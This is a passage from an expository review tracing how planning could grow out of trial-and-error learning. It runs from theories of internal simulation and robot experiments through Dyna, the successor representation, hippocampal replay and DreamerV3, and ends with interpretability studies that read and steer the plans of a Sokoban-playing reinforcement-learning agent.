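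Hesslow's rat needs no inner self to run the simulation or judge its results, since learned emotions evaluate them. He also sees no need for an evolutionary leap, because all mammals share the mechanisms. He says the hypothesis requires no assumptions about "representations", but predicted sensations seem to be representations for the same reason that Kiverstein and Rietveld's re-enactments do.

Grush (2004), in *The emulation theory of representation*, takes his starting point from engineering. Rick Grush, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, proposes that the brain builds circuits that act as models of the body and its surroundings. Copies of motor commands drive these models, which he calls emulators, in parallel with the body itself. He combines forward models with the Kalman filter, a standard method for merging a prediction with an unreliable measurement. In its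 simplest form,

estimate = ŝ + K (s − ŝ)

where K lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the senses are more reliable than the prediction. If the model puts the hand 30 centimetres from the cup, the eyes put it at 34 and K is 0.25, the estimate is 31. With K at zero, the estimate depends on prediction alone, which is the condition for off-line use. Perceiving and imagining are then two ends of a scale, and an animal in fading light would already be moving along it.

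Hesslow's assumption about consequences plays much the same role in his theory as the emulator does in Grush's. The main difference is that Grush's predictor is a separate model, while Hesslow's consists of learned links between areas that already serve action and perception. Hesslow's theory therefore requires fewer additions to an animal's brain, but it explains less about how the links could predict accurately more than a step or two ahead.

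Hurley (2008), in *The shared circuits model (SCM)*, extends the idea to other people. Susan Hurley, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, builds the model in five layers:

1. Feedback control, as in a thermostat.
2. Prediction: a forward model anticipates the feedback, so that a thermostat could turn the heating down before the room became too warm.
3. Mirroring: the links between commands and results also run backwards, so that seeing someone else's movement activates the commands for a similar one.
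4. Held-back output: the system stops the movement while the links stay active, and it monitors whether it is doing so.
5. Simulated input: the system starts from a situation that it is not sensing, such as a move that another person might make.

In this scheme, an agent can predict the results of a movement while holding the movement back, which gives it information for deliberating about its own actions. If it mirrors someone else's action in the same way, without moving, it gets information about what that person is trying to do. Simulated input lets it work out how another person's possible move would affect its own choices, and how its own possible move would affect theirs, as players do in a game of strategy.

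Hurley puts more weight than Hesslow or Grush on monitoring the held-back output. A cat that predicts its landing on a ledge should stretch out its paws if it has jumped, but keep them still if it is only considering the jump. The prediction is the same in both cases, so the cat needs a separate signal to tell a possible action from an actual one. In Hurley's account, the same signal also distinguishes oneself from others, since mirroring produces similar activity whether one acts or watches someone else act.

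Hurley presents the model as an account of how such abilities could arise, without claiming that they did arise this way. Its layers can combine in different orders, so one species might understand others' actions without deliberating and another might do the reverse. This makes the model flexible but hard to refute. Hurley still derives some testable hypotheses from it. For example, if deliberating and understanding others' actions both depend on holding back movement in the same way, people who have trouble deliberating should also have trouble understanding others' actions. Hurley died before the article appeared, and Kiverstein and Clark replied to its critics, several of whom argued that control theory was too limited a framework for social understanding. Hurley had already acknowledged that keeping track of several people, each with several possible actions, probably requires language.

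### Steering on predictions alone

Roboticists began to test such mechanisms in the 1990s. In 1996 Jun Tani gave a mobile robot a recurrent network that learned from the robot's travels to predict what it would sense, and the robot used these predictions to plan. Tani (2007) cites that work in arguing that anticipation lets a system simulate or plan its future, an ability that repeated sensing and responding cannot explain. After the 1996 study, he and Stefano Nolfi trained a network to predict a robot's sensor readings as it moved between two rooms. Patterns in the network came to correspond to corners and corridors, and sequences of those patterns to one room or the other. Tani and Nolfi did not test whether the robot could find its way using these predictions with its sensors switched off.

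In *Exploring Internal Simulation of Perception in Mobile Robots* (2001), Jirenhed, Hesslow and Ziemke simulated a Khepera, a round robot about 5.5 centimetres across, with eight infrared sensors whose range was about equal to its width. An evolutionary algorithm set the connections of a recurrent network that had to steer the robot along corridors without collisions and predict the next sensor readings. The network then ran on sensor input for 200 steps, after which ten blind steps alternated with 40 sighted ones. During the blind steps, the robot kept moving, and the network used each prediction as its next input.

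A typical network continued one turn correctly, failed twice to start a turn in time, and once turned the wrong way. The robot's front sensors rarely detected anything, so the network had learned to predict that their readings would stay the same. This prediction was correct at nearly every step but failed when the robot was about to hit a wall. A predictor that is accurate on average can therefore be useless for planning if its errors occur when a choice has to be made.

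Ziemke, Jirenhed and Hesslow (2005), in *Internal simulation of perception*, changed both the robot's senses and its training. The new simulated sensor covered 30 degrees and reached about 30 centimetres, so its readings changed gradually as the robot approached something. The world consisted of four equal corridors with a rod standing beyond the end of each. The robot could see the rods but not the walls. One small network turned ten sensor readings into speeds for the two wheels, and the evolutionary algorithm trained it first, with real input, by awarding at each step

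f = v₁ + v₂ − |v₁ − v₂|

where v₁ and v₂ are the wheel speeds. This equals twice the speed of the slower wheel, so it rewards going fast and straight. A second network then learned to supply the inputs for the first while the robot drove blind. It earned the same reward, with nothing added for accurate predictions.

In the best-known run, which lasted more than 100 steps, the robot completed a whole circuit blind, including four turns, on a path almost identical to its sighted one. However, the predicted readings looked little like the real ones, and Ziemke and colleagues found no network whose predictions resembled the real readings. The sighted robot turned when it lost sight of a rod and kept turning for five steps. The blind robot turned for four steps under the control of different units, and its predicted readings served as a counter of how far it had gone. Many other runs ended in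 collisions, often after a turn that came slightly too early.

Ziemke and colleagues themselves ask whether this counts as simulating perception. The self-made readings replace absent sensations well enough to steer by, and two networks without memory produced a kind of memory when one fed the other. But a network that counts its steps along a fixed circuit does not have to predict what it would see, and it could not readily use its count to choose between two routes. The robot also always moved, so the experiment tested a chain of self-made inputs but not off-line use. The robot work shows that simple associations are enough to repeat a familiar route without sensory input, which is less than the inner simulation Hesslow had cited it to prove.

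### A robot that tries a step before taking it

In *ReaCog, a Minimal Cognitive Controller Based on Recruitment of Reactive Systems* (2017), Malte Schilling and Holk Cruse of Bielefeld University start from Walknet, a controller modelled on the way stick insects walk. Each of the six legs has one network for swinging forward through the air and another for pushing back against the ground. A leg starts pushing when it touches the ground and starts swinging when it reaches a rear limit. Neighbouring legs can delay or hasten each other's swings. The steps fall into regular gaits without a central plan, and a robot using Walknet can climb over obstacles and cope with the loss of a leg.

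To manage tight curves, Schilling and Cruse had added a body model, a recurrent network that settles into a geometrically possible posture whatever partial information it receives. For steering, the model is pulled by the head like a puppet, and the real legs can copy the way its legs follow. The network can also predict the posture a command would produce, which makes it a forward model. ReaCog adds a way to use the body model when the reflexes fail.

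The demonstration begins with a misplaced step. Schilling and Cruse made the left middle leg and the right hind leg of a simulated robot land about 5 centimetres, or a third of a step, too far forward. The left hind leg was by then stretched far back and due to swing. Lifting it would have left too little support under the rear of the body, and the robot would have tipped backwards. ReaCog dealt with this as follows:

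1. A stability detector responded as soon as the swing command for the left hind leg became active, before the leg left the ground.
2. A switch sent the leg commands to the body model and cut them off from the legs, so the robot stood still while the model moved.
3. Activity spread from the site of the trouble across a layer of units laid out like the legs, with some random noise. The strongest unit won and activated its movement. Movements already in use could not win.
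4. The winner was a push by the left hind leg itself. In the body model, this left the leg in the same difficulty when it tried to swing, and the detector responded again.
5. The model returned to the robot's actual posture, and a further layer of units kept the failed movement from winning twice.
6. The next winner was a backward swing of the left middle leg, which normally belongs to walking backwards. The model ran for the equivalent of four seconds, or three to four steps, without trouble.
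7. The switch returned control to the legs. The robot swung its middle leg back, then lifted its hind leg and settled into a normal gait within about a step.

Schilling and Cruse also ran 200 trials with disturbances at random moments. When one leg landed in the wrong place, the reflexes coped in all 100 trials. When two legs did, the robot became unstable in eight of 100 trials, and reaCog found a solution every time. In six of those eight it moved a leg backwards, and in the other two slowing down was enough. Eight successes are too few to show that the method is reliable, since one that worked only 70 per cent of the time would succeed eight times in a row about once in 17 attempts. In all eight cases, the misplaced legs were also a middle leg and the diagonally opposite hind leg, so the trials tested only one kind of mistake.

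ReaCog is still the clearest working example of off-line use described here. It uses a movement outside the setting its designers provided it for, and it rejects a bad option without suffering the consequences. An investigator could read the intended movement from the winning unit before the leg moved. ReaCog deliberates only in a limited sense, because it accepts the first movement that causes no trouble without looking for a better one. Schilling and Cruse stress that it has no separate planner. It uses the same leg networks and body model to walk and to plan, with three added layers of simple units and a handful of others to keep the stages in order.

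This supports the claim that reasoned behaviour can share mechanisms with adaptive behaviour. It also answers part of Kirsh's objection to Brooks, because reaCog's addition runs the old networks for a new purpose instead of overriding them. It does not show that the ability can develop, because Schilling and Cruse designed the addition by hand and treated the body model as innate. The network also discards a solution once the robot has carried it out, so the same misplaced step would trigger the same search the next time. As for evolution, according to *Walknet, a bio-inspired controller for hexapod walking*, the combination of body model and search mechanism is probably beyond the abilities of insects.

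Robots can learn a body model from experience. Schilling and Cruse describe an earlier four-legged robot, built by Josh Bongard and colleagues, that made random movements, compared the results with several hypotheses about its own shape, and kept the one that fitted best. It used this model only to work out how to walk, and the model played no part in reactive control. Nobody in this line of work had yet combined a body model learned for ordinary movement with a search that developed by itself.

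### Drift, timing and the length of a week

Each predicted step inherits the errors of the one before. Suppose that every step adds a new error ε and multiplies the existing error by g. After n steps the total is

ε (gⁿ − 1) / (g − 1)

With ε at one millimetre and g at 1.1, the error is 16 millimetres after ten steps and more than a metre after 50. If g is 0.9, the error never exceeds ten millimetres. A simulation can therefore run for a long time only if the movement tends to shrink small deviations, as a stable gait does. Even in reaCog's successful trial, one leg behaved differently in the body model and on the robot, so Schilling and Cruse count the first real execution as part of the test. Sensation cannot reveal the drift off-line, because the equation for e does not include s.

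The agent also has to stop moving at the right time. Schilling and Cruse gave reaCog a detector for loss of balance and a fixed sequence of stages to follow, so it would not stop to check whether its route led to a dead end. Hesslow relies on learned fear to stop the agent, which works for dangers that resemble earlier ones. Hurley assumes that an agent can hold back movement and explains what this makes possible, but not how the agent comes to do so at a useful moment. ReaCog must also stand still while it plans, since it has only one body model. People can plan dinner while they walk, and Schilling and Cruse think that a network able to plan while moving might need a second model and a separate circuit to control it.

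The greatest difficulty is getting from predicting a leg's movement to planning a week. ReaCog's body model advances a hundredth of a second at a time, so simulating a week would take about 60 million steps. Even without errors, people could not plan a trip this way, because imagined walks take about as long as real ones. A traveller has to predict in much larger units, such as catching a train or meeting a client, and most of what she has to predict does not follow from her own muscle commands. Ziemke and colleagues likewise conclude that planning needs anticipation at a higher level of abstraction than single time steps. Hoffmann and Pfeifer say that forward models are "still far from any abstract models or symbolic reasoning".

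Some robots predict more than their own bodies. Hoffmann built one that predicted its next camera image from the present one, and it could recognise a dead end while standing still by chaining these predictions. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (Taniguchi, Murata and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "world model" for learned predictors of this wider kind, which can cover the body, the surroundings and other agents. Such a predictor could warn the traveller about a blocked road. But deciding whether she needs a coat for Thursday's meeting also requires units such as "Thursday" and "meeting", which a forward model trained on the sensations that follow each movement does not supply.

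## Adding a learned model to trial and error

A forward model predicts what a movement will lead to, but an agent also needs some measure of which results are worth having. It can get one by trial and error. A standard method is Q-learning, which the computer scientist Christopher Watkins described in 1989. The agent stores a number Q(s, a) for every action a in every situation s, as its estimate of the reward that will follow. When the action brings a reward r and leads to a new situation s′, the agent corrects the estimate:

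new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value stored for any action in the new situation. The learning rate α sets how much each update changes the estimate, and the discount γ makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The method is model-free, because the agent stores how good an action is but not where it leads. Lind's simulated ravens learned by a similar rule.

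Suppose a rat runs down a corridor with food four steps from the entrance. The food is worth 1, α is 1, γ is 0.9, and every value starts at 0. On the first run only the last step gains value, because each earlier step leads to a place whose value is still 0. On the second run the third step leads to a place worth 1, so the third step's value becomes 0.9.

| After run | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
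|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The rat needs four runs before the food affects its choice at the entrance, and in a corridor of 100 steps it would need 100. If it also remembers what followed each step, then after a single run it can apply the same rule to the four remembered steps from last to first, giving them values of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 without moving. If it recalls the steps in random order, it needs about 12 recalls on average, because a step gains value only after the next one has.

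### Dyna

Richard Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, turned this idea into a family of algorithms called Dyna. The version that uses Q-learning works as follows:

1. The agent acts in the real world and corrects the value of the action it took.
2. It records in a world model what reward and what new situation followed.
3. It picks a situation and an action, asks the model what would follow, and corrects the value of that action by the same rule.
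4. It repeats the third step a fixed number of times and then acts again.

A Dyna agent chooses by looking up its stored values, as a habit learner does. Its model only supplies extra practice beforehand. In *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991), Sutton stressed that no planning comes between perception and action. A Dyna rat that had come to dislike its food would therefore press the lever as usual if the experimenter tested it at once. After enough replay it would press less, even if it hadn't pressed the lever in the meantime, provided its model recorded which food the lever brings.

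Sutton tested an earlier version in a simulated maze of 54 squares, some of them blocked. Without replay, the agent learned one more step of the route on each trip. With 100 replayed steps for every real one, it usually found the shortest path by its fourth trip.

Sutton then made the model wrong by changing the maze. In one experiment he closed the short route after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. The Q-learning version, with ten replays per step, reliably found the detour after about 800 more steps. In another he opened a shortcut and kept the old route open, and the same agent never used the shortcut. An agent soon corrects a model that shows a blocked path as open, because it tries the path and is stopped, but it has no reason to try a path that the model shows as blocked, and every replay repeats the mistake. Sutton addressed this by adding a bonus to the reward that grew with the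 square root of the time since the agent had last tried an action. The agent with the bonus found the shortcut, but it also wasted some steps checking places that had not changed.

Christian Balkenius of Lund University brought the idea into behaviour-based robotics. In *Natural Intelligence for Autonomous Agents* (1994), he proposed a reactive layer, a layer above it that learns from reward, and a top layer that learns the results of actions. He likened the upper two layers to Dyna. He argued that the top layer is never essential because the lower layers let the agent manage when its model is poor. This is true if the agent can ignore its model, but in Dyna the model also trains the layer that learns from reward, so errors in the model carry over to that layer.

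### Choosing between habit and planning

An animal might instead keep both its habits and a planner that computes values when needed. It would then have to decide which to follow. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* that the brain follows whichever system is less uncertain about the value of an action.

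Daw, Niv and Dayan's planner learns which situation follows which action and searches ahead through the chain of situations. One new experience can change its estimates everywhere, so it does well when experience is scarce. But a long search takes time and memory, and a brain that takes shortcuts in the search will make errors, which they represented as noise added at each step. The habit learner avoids this noise because it only looks up a stored number, but it needs many runs to get that number right. Neither system ever becomes certain, because the world may change and make old evidence less relevant.

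Suppose that after long training the habit learner's uncertainty settles at 0.020, and the planner's at 0.012 plus 0.005 for each step it has to search. One step from the food, the planner's total is 0.017, below the habit learner's, so the planner controls behaviour. Two steps away, it is 0.022, so the habit learner does.

Simulated rats pressed a lever and then went to a food tray. The planner controlled both actions early in training. After long training, habit controlled the lever press while the planner still controlled the visit to the tray. When two actions earned two different foods, the rats had less experience with each action, and the planner kept control throughout. Real rats show the same pattern when experimenters devalue their food, but the evidence about the tray is weak. In the experiment that Daw, Niv and Dayan relied on, the effect was significant only when the experimenters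 pooled several groups of rats.

Studies of brain damage give stronger support to the idea of two systems. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, stay sensitive to a loss in the food's value even after overtraining. Rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, act out of habit even after moderate training. Each system can evidently control behaviour when the other is damaged.

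One problem with this proposal is that the animal has to run the planner to compare the two uncertainties, so it has to plan before it can decide not to. Daw, Niv and Dayan suggest that an animal could make the comparison at each stage of the search, stop partway, and use a stored value for the rest of the route. It is also unclear whether people's choices come from a mixture of exactly these two systems. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, had a language model write and refine formulas for choices in the two-step task. The resulting formulas fitted the choices of people left out of the search clearly better than either habit alone or the usual mixture of habit and planning.

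### Rats that stop and look

At a junction in a maze, a rat often stops and turns its head towards one path and then the other. Psychologists call this vicarious trial and error. According to *The hippocampus and exploration*, Tolman described three phases. Rats at first choose at random without pausing, then pause often while their choices improve, and finally stop pausing once they have mastered the task. The change from the second phase to the third is consistent with a shift from planning to habit. The first phase also fits, since an animal that doesn't yet know where the paths lead can't compare their outcomes.

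An animal that turns its head may just be looking, so researchers studied the hippocampus, a region essential for memory and navigation. It contains place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular spot. Experimenters who know each cell's spot can read a location from the firing. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish did this with rats in a maze of several T-junctions. *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making* reports that when a rat paused at the junction where a wrong turn had the worst consequences, the location read from its place cells moved ahead of it and along the alternative routes. The rat's brain was representing places it had not yet reached, including some on a path it might not take.

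That doesn't establish that the rat was comparing the paths, because a rat's brain can apparently represent its options in turn without the rat's choice following from this. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, recorded rats running towards a fork at about 50 centimetres a second. At times, hippocampal activity switched between representing the left and right arms every eighth of a second. The rats did not pause or turn their heads when this happened, and the activity did not reliably predict which way they would go.

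In *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026) found a closer link with choice. Their rats crossed a field of platforms towards an unmarked goal. A rat waited on one platform until two neighbouring ones rose, then stepped onto one of them, so it often had to move away from the goal. These forward sweeps of activity tended to point towards the remembered goal, whichever way the rat was facing or moving (137,651 sweeps in five rats). They did so more strongly before correct choices than before mistakes, even after Yu and colleagues allowed for distance.

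This is good evidence that rats represent an absent place and that the representation accompanies better choices, though alertness might improve both. It is weaker evidence of deliberation, because the rats did not know during the wait which two platforms would rise and so could not have been comparing them. The sweeps may instead have indicated a direction. Mesa (2026), in *New findings begin to resolve theta sweep debate*, reports that sweeps swing from left to right by default and narrow onto a target when a rat pursues one. Edvard Moser, whose group observed this in rats chasing food on a string, thinks sweeps are a way of planning over short distances and says their link to longer-range planning is unresolved. Any comparison may take place elsewhere in the brain. In *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (2021), hippocampal sequences represented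 the alternatives, while prefrontal sequences predicted the choice.

When rats rest or stand still, place cells also fire in rapid sequences that trace routes through the maze. This replay is more like Dyna than like deliberation. The review *Awake replay* (2025) finds only marginal evidence that replay guides the next decision and favours the view that it trains the animal for later. *The hippocampus as a generative model* (2026) describes an experiment in which replay was unrelated to the rat's next choice and favoured places where the rat had found reward before and places it had not visited recently. An agent like Sutton's could use such replays to keep its values up to date, but replay may also stop old memories from fading.

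### Predicting places instead of rewards

The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, lies halfway between habit and planning. For each situation, the agent stores how often it expects to visit every other situation from there, and counts later visits for less:

M(s, s′) = expected sum of γᵗ over all future times t at which the agent is in s′

It separately stores the reward R(s′) that it gets on leaving each situation s′. The value of s is the sum of M(s, s′) R(s′) over all s′.

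In the corridor, the entrance's entries in M are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 for the four squares from which the rat takes its steps. Only the last step brings food, so the entrance is worth 0.729. If the rat learns elsewhere that the food makes it ill, and R for the last square changes from 1 to −1, the value of the entrance becomes −0.729 straight away. A rat of this kind would pass the devaluation test without looking ahead. It should also show latent learning, because unrewarded wandering would fill in M and a single meal would supply R. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) studies latent learning in this way. Passing the two classic tests therefore rules out simple habit but does not establish that an animal deliberates.

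This kind of agent has more trouble with changes to the layout. Suppose an experimenter puts the rat down in the third square, where it discovers that the way forward now leads to an empty side room. A planner at the entrance would follow the chain from square to square and find the problem. The successor representation still holds the old 0.729, because the rat has not walked from the entrance since the change. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites an experiment by Momennejad and colleagues in which people had this kind of trouble.

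The agent can learn M by almost the same rule as Q, but it predicts visits to squares instead of reward. It moves the entries for a square towards one visit to that square plus 0.9 times the entries for the next square. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, use this to explain how a brain could build planning on top of trial-and-error learning, and note that the circuits for the two appear to overlap. The result is still only part of a planner. But of the mechanisms here, this is the most promising route from adaptive to reasoned behaviour, because it requires such a small change to a habit learner.

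### Agents that practise in imagination

Sutton's mazes were small enough for a table with an entry for every square. A robot hardly ever sees the same camera image twice, so newer agents use neural networks, which can generalise from one image to a similar one. The best-known is DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. Its world model compresses each image into a short code and learns to predict the next code and the reward from the present code and an action. A second part, the actor, starts from real situations and chooses actions inside the world model for 15 imagined steps. A third part, the critic, estimates the value of what follows the fifteenth step, much as a habit learner's stored value would. The actor and the critic both learn from these imagined sequences.

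With one group of settings, DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, including video games and the control of simulated robots. Without human demonstrations, it also learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft, which requires a long chain of steps such as gathering wood, making tools and mining iron. Like Dyna, it responds to the present situation with a policy improved by imagined practice, and does not look ahead when it acts. The online tutorial *Dyna* lists both Dreamer and TD-MPC among Dyna's successors. TD-MPC searches ahead in compressed codes before acting, so it comes closer to deliberation.

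Errors in the model can build up from step to step, as in a forward model, which limits how far ahead such agents can imagine. Training also makes these errors more harmful, because it steers the actor towards whatever the model predicts will be rewarding. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot can pass through a thin wall to reach its goal, the actor will learn to head for the wall. Short imagined sequences limit the damage, and real experience then corrects the model, as it did when Sutton's agent ran into the closed passage. An agent that learns only from recordings gets no such correction. Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap presented later in 2025, learned to reach Minecraft diamonds from recorded human play and imagined practice alone, so its results depended heavily on the accuracy of its model.

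People designed the machinery for planning in all these systems, and learning supplied its contents. Hafner and colleagues, for example, decided that the agent should have a model, imagine 15 steps, and use those steps to train the actor. The systems therefore show that trial and error can be combined with a learned model, and that the same learning rule works on imagined experience. They do not show a trial-and-error learner developing a model, or a use for one, by itself.

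They do suggest that natural selection could have favoured the combination in small steps. In the corridor, one well-chosen replay after each run cuts the runs needed from four to two, so even a little replay would help an animal that already had habits and some memory of its routes. But the animal would also need to distinguish replayed events from real ones, as Hurley's cat must when it considers a jump. Otherwise it might record imagined food as food it had found. Dyna avoids this because Sutton wrote a rule that only real steps can change the model.

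## Planning inside networks trained only by reward

The designers of Dyna and DreamerV3 built in both a model and a routine for using it. A more direct test of whether planning can develop from trial and error is to leave both out, train a network only to earn reward, and then examine what has formed inside it. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind trained such a network, and other groups later examined its inner workings.

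The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player has to get four boxes onto four marked squares in a small warehouse. She moves one square at a time and pushes a box by walking into it, but she can't pull. A box pushed into a corner can't be moved out, and a box in the wrong corridor can cut her off from the others. She may then make another hundred moves in a level that can no longer be solved. Kirsh argued that a creature can rely on present cues only where its actions have no irreversible bad effects, and Sokoban doesn't meet that condition.

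### An agent with no model and no search

Each of the three layers in Guez and colleagues' network stores a set of numbers for every square of the board and updates them from the numbers at neighbouring squares, using the same connection strengths everywhere. The network runs through its layers three times before each move and carries the numbers over to the next move. A final stage turns these numbers into a probability for each move and an estimate, v, of the reward still to come.

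When the agent has played on and collected a reward g, the training algorithm changes the connections in proportion to

(g − v) ∇ log π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability that the network gave to the move it made, and ∇ log π(a) is the change in the connections that would most increase that probability. Training makes a move more likely if it leads to more reward than expected and less likely if it leads to less. The agent earns ten points for finishing a level and one for each box it puts on a target. It loses one point for each box it takes off a target and a hundredth of a point per step. Training does not reward it for predicting future states of the board.

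Guez and colleagues tested this network and several others on levels they had not trained on.

| Network | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating network with a board-shaped memory | 80% | 99% |
| Deep network with no memory (ResNet) | 14% | 96% |
| Network built to run imagined sequences (I2A) | 21% | 84% |
| Memory network without the board layout (LSTM) | 5% | 74% |
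| Network built to imitate a tree search (ATreeC) | 1% | 57% |

The two networks with built-in planning machinery did worse than the one without it. The best network had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by just 3.5 per cent on levels with seven.

High scores could still come from a large stock of good rules of thumb, so Guez and colleagues also gave the network more time. They made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board did not change during the wait, so the agent gained no information, but it solved about 5 per cent more levels of medium difficulty. The memory network without the board layout did not improve. Improving with extra time is one sign of deliberation, although a recurrent network might need the time only for its internal state to settle. Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour, which left open what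 the network was doing internally.

### Reading the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained an agent of the same design for 250 million steps and looked for a plan inside it. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

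Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, and they looked for two facts about each square. The first was whether the agent would step onto it later in the level, and from which direction. The second was whether the agent would push a box off it, and in which direction. Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. These values depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers let it finish each level and then labelled the squares of the earlier boards.

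They read the facts with linear probes, which are very simple classifiers trained on a network's inner activity. If g is the list of 32 numbers that one layer holds for a square, the probe gives each value k a score

score(k) = wₖ · g

and picks the value with the highest score. The weights wₖ come from 3,000 levels that the agent played, and Bush and colleagues tested them on 1,000 others. A probe with only 160 weights is unlikely to work out a plan by itself. Probes that received the board instead of the network's activity did far worse, so the network must have computed the information. Probes that also saw the eight surrounding squares did hardly any better, so the network keeps the plan for each square at the matching place in its memory.

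Bush and colleagues then drew the probes' outputs on the board as arrows, which mostly joined into routes from boxes to targets. In one level, the first arrows showed a box going the short way, down a corridor to the nearest target. The box would have blocked the corridor, and the agent could not have got behind it or reached another box. Over the next few passes through the network, the arrows changed to a longer route that worked. In other levels, the network changed which box would go to which target.

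The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. This resembles bidirectional search, which can greatly reduce the number of paths to check. With four choices at each step, searching for a ten-step route from one end may mean checking 4¹⁰ paths, about a million, while two five-step searches cover about 2,000 in total. Bush and colleagues infer the resemblance to bidirectional search from examples, many of them in levels they designed to make plans easy to see. They did measure the plan improving with time. When they held the agent still for five steps, the probes predicted its later behaviour more and more accurately.

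### Changing the plan

A readable plan might accompany the agent's choices without causing them. To test this, Bush and colleagues altered the plan by adding a probe's weights to the network's activity at a chosen square:

g′ = g + wₖ

In 200 levels, the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and it normally took the short one. Bush and colleagues changed the network's memory, adding the probe's weights for "never" at squares on the short path and those for the right direction at the first square of the long one. The agent then solved the level by the long path in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which layer they changed. Random weights of similar size had this effect in about 30 per cent of cases. In another 200 levels they tried to send a box by a longer route, and succeeded in 56, 73 and 81 per cent of cases in the three layers. They had marked only the start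 of each long route, but the network filled in the rest, and the probes detected the new route in its memory.

The levels were simple, and each set consisted of 25 designs in eight rotated or mirrored versions. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), at the research organisation FAR.AI, ran a harder test in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. On standard difficult levels, they changed the direction in which the network planned to push a box. The agent followed the new direction 49 per cent of the time. When they tried all three alternative directions, at least one worked in 82 per cent of cases. The change seemed to fail mainly when the push would have left the box stuck. Changing the path the agent planned to walk worked only 7 per cent of the time, so the plan for the boxes influences behaviour much more than the plan for the agent's own steps. The probes could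 also predict box movements about 50 steps ahead.

In Bush and colleagues' agent, readable plans and the benefit of thinking time developed together during training. They saved a copy of the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million, then measured how well probes could read each copy's plan and how many more levels it solved when given five steps to think. This is weaker evidence than the interventions, because many abilities improve early in training. But a benefit that came long before any readable plan would have counted against their account.

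### How the connections build a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, dispensed with probes and traced the connections themselves. The network has 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square. They found that 59 of these channels carry parts of routes. One, for example, is high at a square if a box there is due to move right. The network builds a route as follows:

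1. Boxes and targets raise the numbers in these channels at nearby squares.
2. Connections between neighbouring squares extend the route one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Weaker connections allow it to turn.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which stop the route. These numbers can also spread back along it, erasing its last steps so that another route can grow.
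4. Where two directions compete at one square, each inhibits the other, and the stronger one survives.

When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the inhibiting connections, two rival routes stayed active at the same time. When they wiped what the 59 channels carried over from the previous step, the agent's success rate dropped by 58 per cent, compared with 11 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels. They found the same kinds of connection in four more networks trained from different random starting settings.

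The connections that extend a route encode what a push does, since a box pushed right ends up one square to the right. They therefore amount to part of a world model, and training for reward alone produced them. Toto, Matarić's landmark-mapping robot, also found its way by spreading activity from the goal, but Matarić had designed the units that spread it.

The network only partly deliberates. It abandons routes that run into obstacles and settles conflicts between routes, but it does not seem to work out how good each complete route would be. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each plan and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the best. The later study found that the network favours short routes because they join up sooner, and that it does not count their length.

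### Walking in circles to gain time

An agent also has to stop acting while it plans. The walking robot reaCog stopped because its designers had given it a detector for loss of balance. The Sokoban agent has no such detector and, in its usual form, no way to stand still. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, mostly in the first five steps of a level, although every step reduces its reward.

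Their evidence suggests that most of these circles give the network time to plan. The planned route grew by about 2.0 squares per step during a circle and by 1.4 at comparable moments outside one. Making the agent wait six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained new networks with a "stay" move that carried a smaller penalty than walking, the networks used it more often the smaller the penalty was, while the total number of wasted steps hardly changed. Reward training had produced both a way of planning and a habit of delaying action when planning would help, much as rats pause at a junction while still learning a maze.

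In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and the question Bush and colleagues had asked, but withheld Bush and colleagues' paper and web access. On average, the research agents recovered 8.3 of that paper's 11 findings. They were better at locating the Sokoban agent's plan than at changing it, and they did not find that it searches from both ends. This further check is not fully independent, because Chung had worked on the original study and the research agents' language models may have been trained on the published paper.

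### How much computation a policy needs

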